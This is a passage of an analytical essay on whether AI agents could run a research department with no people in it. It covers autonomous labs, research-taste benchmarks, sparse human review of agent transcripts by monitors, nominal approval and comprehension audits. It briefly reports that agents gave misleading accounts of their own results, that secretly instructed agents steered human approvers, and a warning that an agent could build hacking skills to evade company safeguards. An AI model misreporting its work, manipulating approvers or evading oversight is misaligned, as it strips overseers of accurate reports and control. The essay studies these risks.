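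The early robot scientist Adam formed hypotheses about yeast and tested them without human help, in work its developers reported in 2009. People then confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments, as *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* recounts. Language models have let its successors investigate a much wider range of questions, but people still set the priorities 17 years later. A machine that can complete the whole experimental loop therefore won't necessarily replace the people in a laboratory soon afterwards.

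#### Repairs from bed

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them and measure the resulting materials through the night, and an AI agent proposes the next experiments. The work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The robots can't always restart it, so a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to solve the problem.

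- Before the experiments, people designed the process, set the direction and improved the machines. Early on, they had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.
- During the experiments, students responded to alerts and tried to repair faults remotely.
- Afterwards, people checked and interpreted the results.

A student who frees a jammed rack isn't making a scientific decision, but is still part of the laboratory, like a technician who looks after its instruments. Automating manual jobs such as this one or refilling bottles would require better robots, rather than agents that are better at science.

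The A-Lab has also had a problem with scientific judgement. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. More robots or more student repairs wouldn't have prevented this. People had also checked the paper, as authors and reviewers, so having people involved doesn't guarantee good judgement.

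Some failures require people both to judge results and to make repairs. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, warns of contamination, sample mix-ups and gradual changes in conditions. Unlike a jammed rack, which stops the experiment and alerts a student, a contaminated sample may go through the whole process and produce a believable number. Someone has to find the result suspicious before anyone knows there is something to repair. A laboratory that lets its repair staff go may therefore also lose people who notice when a result looks wrong.

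AI research mostly avoids physical problems of this kind, but its failures can also go unnoticed. A bug can contaminate a test with training data, just as a dirty instrument can contaminate a sample, and the resulting score can look normal.

### The human roles that remain

The table lists the main things people did in each project. "Help" includes physical work and rescuing a project when it ran into trouble, but not supplying the electricity and computing that a conventional department would also buy.

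| Case | How people set the direction | How people helped during the work | How people reviewed the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing ten faults in AI models | Chose the faults, tests and rules | No regular part; AI monitors approved the code | Tried the best methods on larger models |
| InnovationEval | Chose the problem and the method to beat | No part in the research | Checked every claim and removed lucky gains |
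| Shadow evaluations | Wrote the research questions | Repaired software, extended the deadline, asked for rewrites | Graded the papers and studied the logs |
| The AI Scientist | Chose the workshop | No part in writing the papers | Selected three papers and reviewed them |
| OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks | Chose the tasks | Intervened in over half of the successes | Corrected mistakes that agents left behind |
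| Navier–Stokes | Posed the problem and chose to attempt it | Supplied computing for 10,000 agents | Mathematicians must accept any proof |
| AutoDNA | Chose the experiment | Restocked supplies and maintained machines | Reported the result |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein laboratory | Chose the process and the goal | Supplied new chemicals | Compared the cost with an earlier result |
| Chalmers yeast system | Chose yeast and set research priorities | Provided and updated the robot | Interpreted the results in context |
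| A-Lab | Set the direction and decided what to test next | Dealt with jams, spills and shortages | Verified and interpreted the results |

People have withdrawn most from the middle of projects. In several of the machine learning cases, they had almost nothing to do between the start and the finish. In all ten cases, people set the direction and decided how much money or equipment to commit. Most of their instructions were much narrower than the short charter that a department without people could start with.

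The review column is harder to interpret because people ran most of these projects to find out what agents could do, and would have checked the results even if the agents had made no mistakes. InnovationEval is better evidence that review was necessary, since the agents' own accounts would have misled anyone who relied on them.

### A week compared with a year

Most of the machine learning projects lasted less than a week. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 unattended runs with 18 models, all on the problem of training a small language model as quickly as possible. The longest run took eight days. Short runs can show that agents have the necessary skills and expose faults, such as misleading reports, that would do more damage over a longer period.

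These projects can't show whether agents would find enough worthwhile work. Chen and colleagues' teams spent up to 48 hours on each fault. At that rate, one team would need about 180 new problems a year, each with its own set of tests. People could prepare ten problems in advance, but a department without people would have to find the rest itself and recognise when a line of research was no longer useful. None of the projects required agents to do this over many months. The agents also started with working equipment and a fresh budget, so they didn't have to recover from bad decisions they had made half a year earlier.

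The failures also prove less than they might seem to. Leading conferences reject most papers that people write, and human departments survive many failed projects. A department of agents could also avoid open questions and specialise in problems where progress is easy to measure. The claim about 2036 requires only one working department, so results like Chen and colleagues' may be more relevant than the two rejected papers. The agents would still have to build reliable tests for new problems, but that is a narrower skill than answering any question a researcher might ask.

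The poor results may not hold for later models, because models are improving quickly. Owen and Bye agree that recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year ago would have. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, is no longer Anthropic's best model, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer ones. Their collaborators' forecasts about engineering were too pessimistic even for a model available this summer. A department could start as late as the end of 2035 and still qualify, which leaves nine years for further progress. An agent's failure in a six-day test in 2026 may be weak evidence of what agents will be able to do by then.

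But better scores don't always mean agents can take over a job. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 still fell short on InnovationEval, although they probably knew the answer. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index of general capabilities. So the skills needed for these tests of real work may be improving more slowly than scores on the index.

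A longer experiment could help settle the matter. A company could give agents a one-sentence charter, a fixed budget and three months, and let them choose their own problems and build their own tests. If other teams adopted the results without repairing them first, that would be much stronger evidence for the claim about 2036 than another high score on a problem that people had prepared.

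## Human high-level decisions: direction, review and approval

Even if a company ran that experiment, a person would have to write the one-sentence charter. A sceptic could conclude that no department can ever be free of people, however capable its agents become. The argument has three premises:

1. A department needs goals.
2. It can't supply its own ultimate goals.
3. Those who supply them are people.

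So people are always involved in the department. If the argument is sound, the claim about 2036 is false no matter how capable agents become.

### Testing the argument from goals

The first premise is hard to deny, because a working department has to choose its next problem, and it can't prefer one problem to another unless something counts as better. But the goal can be very broad. An institute for pure mathematics may have a goal little more specific than "prove interesting theorems".

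The second premise depends on the word "ultimate". Agents can set intermediate goals. If the aim is to make models cheaper, and long documents cost the most to process, agents can work out that they should focus on long documents. But their ultimate goals depend on some standard they didn't choose, which comes from their training or instructions. The same is true of people. A scientist who wants to cure malaria was influenced partly by parents, teachers and funders. If having an outside source for ultimate goals means that agents don't set their own goals, then human departments don't either.

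More worryingly, the second premise could also be false because training can give a model goals that nobody intended. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent in charge of research could use computing power to improve its own hacking skills so that it could get around the company's safeguards. Because no person would have given the department that goal, it would count as a zero-human department, though not one that anybody should want.

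The third premise is true today and will probably be true of the first department without people, since somebody has to found it. An AI chief executive might later set the department's goals, but its own goals would trace back to a person.

But "involved" then means very little. The premises show only that a person once supplied a goal, while the conclusion requires a person who takes part in the department's work now. The trust created by Henry Wellcome's will still funds medical research, but nobody counts Wellcome, who died in 1936, among its staff.

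People can set a department's goals without belonging to it. The directors of a drug company may decide that it will work on cancer rather than heart disease, and how much it will spend, but nobody lists them among its researchers. If we count only the roles that a conventional department would count as its own, replacing the scientists with agents doesn't turn the directors into research staff.

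A sceptic can reasonably reply that boards can give human researchers little direction because boards and researchers share so many assumptions. A board that asks for a cheaper model needn't add that nobody should fake the test results or break into another company's computers. If agents need to be told such things, and then need someone to check that they comply, their board will do much more than an ordinary board does. This is a reason to measure how much direction the agents get, but it doesn't show that they will always need more than people do.

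### Three measures of outside direction

Three measures can help distinguish a distant board from a person who works in the department under another title: how often outside direction comes, how specific it is, and how often it overrules the department.

The **frequency** of human decisions is most useful when compared with the number of decisions the department makes. If agents start 200 projects a year, a manager who talks to them every morning could be choosing most of the projects individually, but a board that meets once a year could not.

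**Specificity** is the share of the department's options that a direction rules out. Suppose the agents are considering 100 promising projects. "Make language models cheaper to run" might leave 60 of them, while "find a better attention method for contracts" might leave two, in which case the person who gave the direction has made nearly all of the choice.

**Overruling** is the share of the department's own decisions that outsiders reverse. It is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a board that reverses nothing all year may be satisfied or may not be reading the reports. The agents may also have learned to propose only what the board will accept, in which case the board has a lot of influence that is not reflected in the count.

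Any one of these measures can mislead on its own, because a single detailed order can determine a year's work, while a daily message to "carry on" decides nothing. The table applies all three measures to hypothetical arrangements.

| Outside direction | How often | How specific | How often it overrules | Do people take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A founder's charter | Once | A broad aim | Never | No |
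| A board that grants a yearly budget | Once a year | A broad aim and a sum of money | Almost never | No, as in a human department |
| A client who orders one study | Once | The problem and the test of success | Never | Yes, the client has set the direction |
| An executive who picks projects for an hour a month | 12 times a year | Particular projects | A few times a year | Yes |
| A strategy office that approves every plan | Weekly | Particular experiments | Often | Yes |

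The board in the second row can meet even the strictest reading of "zero humans" if it grants the money before the year begins and then takes no further part. No clear line separates the second row from the fourth, and people could disagree about whether a board that met every quarter to rank five research areas would qualify. An auditor could at least ask whether people at a comparable human laboratory would consider such a board management or researchers.

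Companies don't publish figures like these. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and suggest that outside organisations design the surveys. Such data would be a start, but a survey can more easily establish that an executive consulted an agent than whether the executive or the agent made the decision.

### Can agents choose what to research?

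AI agents designed every experiment in the Anthropic safety project published in April 2026. "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played," Anthropic wrote in June. People asked the agents to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the result was no better than the weak supervisor's own, and 100% meant that it was as good as training the strong model on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% using about $18,000 of computing.

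By the three measures, people's role was small but decisive. They gave direction once and apparently overruled nothing. But that direction was extremely specific, because their scoring rubric defined in advance what would count as progress. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and no score on the original problem could have revealed that.

Anthropic has also tested smaller choices of direction. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person or the AI made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

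Anthropic picked these moments because the human choice was weak, which gave the models an advantage. In a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If strong and weak moments were equally common, a model with those two rates would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. That is fairly good for a job that people regard as the core of research, but the judge was a version of Claude and might have favoured suggestions like its own.

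#### Predicting which idea will work

A more objective test uses experiments whose results are already known. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. They removed the results and asked a language model which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks. To prevent the model from remembering the answer, every test pair included an idea published after the model's training data ended.

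Ordinary models did no better than guessing. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers, it chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new cases. On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 64.4% right and 25 human specialists got 48.9%, even though each human answer was the majority view of five people.

The comparison with people is much weaker evidence than the 77%, because it covers only 45 pairs. The system got 29 right (64%) and the specialists got 22 (49%). When Wen and colleagues counted only the best specialist on each topic, whom they identified from the same test, the human score rose to 60%.

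A model could also do well by always picking the newer idea, because both ideas in a pair came from the results of one paper, and researchers usually publish when their new method beats the old one. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. It also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, which suggests that the skill is real but smaller than the main result implies.

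Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that even a small model can learn to predict which of two research ideas will do better. After training on pairs from public leaderboards, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. When they trained the small model to give reasons as well, its accuracy fell to about 71%. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 lost all its gains when they trained it on its own explanations. A department of agents could use a good predictor that can't give reasons, but a person who had to approve its choices would have little basis for judging them.

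All these predictors choose between two ideas that someone else came up with, on a benchmark that someone else picked. They could help a department decide what to try first, but not whether a better score on that benchmark is worth pursuing.

#### Designing a series of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer to a researcher's daily work. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and tests the last two. A model proposes experiments on one of eight unpublished problems, and a separate coding agent carries them out, so the model can't win by being a better programmer. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a powerful chip. The 24 human experts had the same coding agent and limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

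The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. The newest models have therefore improved mainly in how quickly they reach a good result.

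Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality. Of 540 solutions that models submitted, none contained a component that was new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined known techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known techniques and 20% were standard recipes with adjusted settings. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to produce a new idea, or the problems may not have needed one.

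The most important result for a department without people comes from four of the problems, on which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule so that models had to guess what a good result would look like and build their own tests. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison is harsh because the experts had seen the scoring rule. Still, a department that chose its own problems would nearly always have to work without a scoring rule. Opus 5.0 often built its tests from public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test's contents. The older Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Models therefore differ in how well they build their own tests, and this skill may well improve.

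The strongest human experts were also better at knowing when to believe a result. They began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

#### Does the choice of problem matter?

None of these tests requires an agent to decide which problem deserves a year of work. People still make that decision at the leading companies. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, but that people still set its research priorities. Pistillo and colleagues consider decision-making the least advanced part of the handoff to agents. These are the companies' own accounts, but a company that wants to impress investors with its automation has little reason to invent a human role.

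Anthropic considers the objection that the choice still left to people is the one that matters most. It replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is already good at.

The reply is more persuasive for the claim about 2036 than for Anthropic's own purposes. A company that wants to lead its industry may need excellent judgement about where to go next, but a functional department only needs to find some problems whose solutions outsiders will use, even if it is as slow and unoriginal as many human departments. If agents only have to choose adequately, the evidence that they are becoming competent at smaller choices counts for more, although nobody has yet let them make large choices for long enough to show whether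 they can.

### How much people still review

People have withdrawn further from review than from direction. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' actions a week, and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so which transcripts people read depends partly on what those systems pass on.

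Pistillo and colleagues convert this into a share of everything the agents do, but they have to infer the percentages because Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts its agents produce in total. Anthropic says that monitors flag one or two in every thousand, which would mean a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, with people reviewing between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of them. Elsewhere in the report, they give a more cautious figure of "less than 0.01%", a limit at least a hundred times higher. The Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, they infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding sessions went to a person.

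The percentages describe a search for dangerous or forbidden behaviour, so they don't measure how much of the research people check. They exclude, for example, an engineer reading the code her agent has written or a scientist looking through the results of an experiment. They don't show that people ignore 99.99% of what agents produce.

However, ordinary checking seems to be getting less thorough. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied more than 2,000 public code repositories, most of them from AI developers. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

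People seem to be doing at least as much reviewing as before, but on far more code. If the amount of code nearly triples and comments per line fall by a little over half, the total number of comments still rises by about 30%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures cover somewhat different groups. Public projects may also differ from company laboratories, where Bodkin and colleagues couldn't make these counts.

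AI systems can fill some of the gap. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs.

Human reviewers are also slow to clear a surge of flags. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reviewers reading 50 a week would need nearly two years to finish, though a company would presumably speed up the review in an emergency.

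If each of the 50 transcripts takes an hour to read, Anthropic's readers do about one and a half full-time jobs. That is very little human time for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. Whether the company could do without these readers depends on what they catch that the monitors and filters get wrong. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated this last stage, so nobody outside the company can tell.

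### Approval in name only

A person can also approve a decision without making it. Suppose an agent recommends a large training run, attaches 40 pages of analysis and asks a director to sign by noon. She can't check the analysis and has never regretted signing before, so she signs. This is nominal approval. The company's records show a human decision, but the outcome would have been the same if the agent had decided alone.

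Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research that models drive, and that he himself barely looks at raw code any more. Anthropic has written that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that AI agents can easily steer the people who approve their work. Pistillo and colleagues report that participants had help from agents secretly instructed to favour one option, and chose that option 86% of the time. How alarming this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway, but it at least shows that people can approve a decision that an agent was told to bring about.

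Bodkin and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that approval without comprehension is meaningless. A director who doesn't understand a proposal can still refuse to fund it, or delay it because a rival company has just had an accident. She also takes responsibility for it, which may make the company more careful about what it sends her. Even a nominal approver counts as a person in the department, but her presence is poor evidence that the department needs people.

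### Testing whether approval is real

To test human approvers directly, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies plant flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many of the flawed ones people override. American airport security similarly projects images of imaginary weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose correct results the examiners already know. Apollo Research has tested companies' AI monitors with planted failures, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors.

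To judge how well people review proposals, we need to know what share of the good ones they reject as well as what share of the bad ones, because an approver who rejected everything would catch 100% of the bad ones. Suppose a company hides 20 flawed proposals among 180 sound ones. One approver rejects 18 of the flawed proposals (90%) and nine of the sound ones (5%). Another rejects one flawed proposal and nine sound ones, which is 5% of each. The second approver looks quite strict after turning down ten proposals, but did no better than someone picking ten at random would on average.

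Even the first approver may be replaceable if an AI reviewer would have caught the same 18. To show that the department needs her, the company would have to plant flaws that its AI reviewers miss. People pay more attention when they suspect a test, so the results will probably make everyday approval look better than it is. Someone also has to stop planted proposals from going ahead if they are approved.

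Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding instead. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new training method, and call in the people responsible at short notice. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. They have to explain how the method works, why they chose it and what went wrong. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably.

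At least one person in the group has to understand each important aspect of the work. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until somebody has filled the gap in understanding. After repeated fails, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues want no individual to suffer for a bad result, because people who feared for their jobs would have a strong reason to cram or cheat.

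The company wouldn't have to audit every project. If a share *f* of its projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if only one in 20 would. Random audits are therefore much better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single project that nobody understands.

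Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that no company has tried this, and that the grading rules are immature. The auditors might depend on the company for money or access, and competition could push companies to water the audits down. Passing also proves less than it seems to. A team might understand every detail of its agents' work and still approve all of it, because the work is good. Comprehension audits show whether people could exercise judgement, and planted proposals show whether they do. (Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight likewise has two parts, understanding the process and exercising informed control over it.)

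Under the proposed rules, auditors who can't hold a meeting about the work mark it "Unable to Assess", and the company has to treat it like a failure until they can. A department without people would have nobody to send to the meeting, so a company that adopted binding audits for all its research could not run such a department, however well the agents worked.

### What the law requires

Some laws already require a human to make certain decisions. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every company board to have at least one director. Every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being, so an AI system can't join a board even if it makes better decisions than the people on it.

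But this rule is about the company, and it doesn't require a director to choose experiments or check results. Delaware's directors have to manage the business or oversee those who do, and they may delegate most of the work. Courts expect them to make a good-faith effort to monitor serious legal risks, so a board that never asked about its research department would be taking a legal risk. It could meet that duty by setting up a reporting system and reading the reports, as boards do for departments staffed by people.

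The difference between overseeing a research department and working in it is hardest to see in a company with one director and no other staff. If she only grants a yearly budget and reads the accounts, she is acting as the board, and the department can still have no people in it. If she also picks the projects, she is working in the department, whatever her title. Both arrangements satisfy the law, so it is a poor guide to how many people the research needs.

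American patent law bears more directly on the research itself. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that only a natural person can be one. Guidance that the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. To count as the inventor, a person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. Someone who only gives an agent a broad goal and recognizes the value of the result is unlikely to qualify.

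If only agents conceive the new attention method, the company can't properly patent it in the United States. It can still use the method, keep it secret or publish it, so the department would still work. Losing patents would hurt a drug company, which depends on them to recover the cost of trials, far more than an AI laboratory that keeps its best methods to itself. This is another reason to expect the first zero-human department to appear in AI research.

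A company can sometimes have a human inventor without a human researcher. For example, agents might discover that blocking a certain enzyme slows a disease, and a chemist in the product division might then conceive a drug that blocks it. She is the drug's inventor, though she has never worked for the research department. But if the company wants to patent something the research department invented, whoever conceived the invention did some of the department's research. The company therefore can't honestly name a human inventor on that patent and also say that the department had no people.

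Pistillo and colleagues report that senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the most consequential decisions at AI companies. They mention approving expensive training runs, releasing models and weakening the controls on agents as decisions a company might reserve for people. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" but hasn't said which ones.

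A decision reserved for a person puts that person in the department if the decision is about research. A chief executive who approves the release of a model that uses the attention agents' finished method is deciding what the company sells, so she is outside the department. If the agents need her signature before they can run their own large experiments, she is authorising research. A department that ran only experiments too small to need a signature could work for a year without one.

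A stricter rule could close that gap. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, declared that AI systems should copy or improve themselves only when people explicitly approve and help. Bodkin and colleagues think companies should follow this rule until someone can make a strong case that AI research is safe without it. If it became law, it would require a person inside any department whose agents improve their own models. It would not obviously apply to agents that study batteries or yeast. For now it is only a declaration, and not every developer accepts the idea behind it. Bodkin and colleagues mention a startup called Recursive that openly aims for self-improving AI and is working on automated ways to catch its systems cheating.

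## Whether automation would reach the last person

No law yet forbids a research department without people. Once agents can run one, its existence will depend on whether somebody wants to remove the last person. Those who argue that companies will want to usually cite speed.

### What people cost in time

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for machines with many processors, shows how much a few people can slow an otherwise automated project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 10 days of work by people. If agents do the other 90 days' work 100 times faster, in 0.9 days, the project takes 10.9 days and is 9.2 times faster. If agents also did the people's work 100 times faster, the project would take one day and be 100 times faster.

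If people account for a share *h* of a project's time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the project becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. The table shows how this speedup changes as people's share shrinks.

| People's part of the original 100 days | Time the project now takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| 1 day | 2.0 days | 50 times |
| 0.1 days | 1.1 days | 91 times |
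| None | 1 day | 100 times |

If the automated part of a project takes one day, cutting people's part from ten days to one makes the whole project more than five times faster, but removing the last tenth of a day of their work makes it only 10% faster. Amdahl's law therefore gives a much stronger reason to reduce people's work to a couple of hours than to eliminate it.

However, what matters is how long the project waits for people, which can be far longer than they spend working. An approval that takes five minutes can hold up a project for 12 hours if the request arrives in the evening. That would add 50% to the length of a project that agents could otherwise finish in 24 hours.

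*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, makes clear that this figure covers interactive sessions, so it leaves out agents that work unattended. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. According to Inc. Russia, the share of interactive sessions that staff use to manage other agents has risen from 10% to 22%.

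A session that never had to wait would finish in a fifth of the time. Anthropic would not necessarily do five times as much research without its staff, though, because a waiting agent uses hardly any computing power and a researcher can run other agents while it waits. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

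If two companies have equally good agents and only one of them waits for people, the other will pull ahead. Pistillo and colleagues expect this competitive pressure to drive out the remaining people, partly because each further step of automation speeds up the work more than the one before. In the example, removing the first of the ten human days raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 10.1, while removing the last raises it from 50 to 100. AI companies also believe that an early advantage could turn into a lasting lead, which would make even a short delay damaging.

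### When computing power is the limit

So far, the example assumes that only people hold the project back. But AI research also needs experiments, and a laboratory's chips can run only so many at once. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading researchers that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today. When chips are this scarce, choosing the next experiment sooner doesn't help much, because no chips are free to run it. A bad choice also wastes chips that a better experiment could have used.

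To include this in the example, let *q* be the value of an average experiment chosen by agents divided by the value of one chosen by people. With people, the project runs at 9.2 times its original speed. Without them, it runs at 100 times its original speed, but its useful progress is only 100 × *q*. The two arrangements progress equally fast when *q* is 0.092, so agents could learn less than a tenth as much from each experiment and still keep up.

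Suppose the laboratory has enough chips for only ten times as many experiments as before. Removing people then raises the speed from 9.2 to 10. The break-even value of *q* is always the speed with people divided by the speed without them, so it becomes 0.92. If the agents' choices were 10% worse, the laboratory would do better to keep its people.

| Most experiments the chips allow | Speed with people | Speed without people | Break-even *q* |
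|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.2 times | 100 times | 0.09 |
| 50 times as many | 9.2 times | 50 times | 0.18 |
| 20 times as many | 9.2 times | 20 times | 0.46 |
| 10 times as many | 9.2 times | 10 times | 0.92 |
| 5 times as many | 5 times | 5 times | 1 |

Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste gives a very rough idea of what *q* might be, because it compares the computing power that agents and experts need to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on problems that mostly came with a visible scoring rule. At that *q*, removing people would be worthwhile however scarce the chips were. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 0.54 when it had to guess the rule, which is closer to the situation of a department that chooses its own problems. At 0.54, removing people would be worthwhile only if the chips allowed at least 17 times as many experiments.

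It isn't clear which row of the table describes a real laboratory. METR saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these limits. METR's finding also doesn't mean that computing power is plentiful, since a company can keep making progress while its experiments wait for chips.

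### Weak links and O-rings

Economists describe the same problem more generally using the idea of weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) treats research as a large set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, and asks how their outputs combine.

If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and AI raises one of them to a million, the combined result depends on whether the tasks can replace each other. If they can, an ordinary average describes the result, which rises to about 500,000. If they can't, just as a brilliant analysis can't make up for missing data, a harmonic mean is more suitable. It stays close to the smaller number and rises only to about 2. Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean, and Jones cites estimates that a typical scientific field behaves in roughly this way. Those estimates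 come from comparing human collaborators, so they may not hold for machines. Jones's computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

In Jones's main example, machines perform half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending. If AI became infinitely good at the tasks machines already do, each dollar would buy only 2.25 times as much progress. If it also took over a quarter of the tasks people do, the figure would rise to 4 times. If it took over nine-tenths of them, the figure would be 225 times.

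The last few human tasks look enormously important in these limits only because the AI is assumed to be infinitely productive. If AI instead became 100 times more productive, Jones's formula gives 59 times as much progress when people keep a tenth of their tasks, 188 times when they keep a hundredth, and 225 times when they keep none. Automating the last hundredth would therefore add about 20%, which would be useful but hardly decisive.

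Removing people matters even less in fields such as drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experiments, which remain slow. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are mental.

A step can also be weak because someone does it badly. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, describes production in which one poor step spoils the product. Suppose a research project has ten steps and needs all of them to succeed to produce a usable result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the project succeeds 90% of the time. If one of the steps succeeds only half the time, the project succeeds 46% of the time, and perfecting the other nine would raise that only to 50%.

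A person who raises that weak step from 50% to 99% becomes more valuable as the agents around her improve. If the other nine steps each succeed 90% of the time, she adds 19 percentage points to the project's success rate. If they each succeed 99% of the time, she adds 45. A company would therefore have the most reason to keep her once agents had taken over everything else. But an agent that did her step better than she does would also be most valuable at that point. In O-ring production, the company would choose whichever of them did the step better, and her salary would hardly affect the choice.

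### A model in which one person always stays

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, applies similar ideas to the number of people in a laboratory. His model rests on four main assumptions:

- Every laboratory has exactly one leader, who has limited attention and whom AI can't replace.
- The rest of the work is execution. A fixed share of it always needs people, and AI gradually takes over the remainder.
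- An AI system costs less per task than a person, and neither price changes.
- More execution produces more results, but with diminishing returns, because the leader has to spread her attention more thinly.

AI makes execution cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more work and needs more people. But AI also does a growing share of that work, so each project needs fewer people. The team can grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it can't grow again.

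The table is for a laboratory that starts with a leader and ten other people. It uses Fourie's benchmark values, in which an AI task costs a tenth as much as a human one, and assumes that AI can eventually do all the execution.

| Share of execution that AI does | People in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| 50% | 23 |
| 80% | 49 |
| 93% (the peak) | 66 |
| 99% | 26 |
| 100% | 1 |

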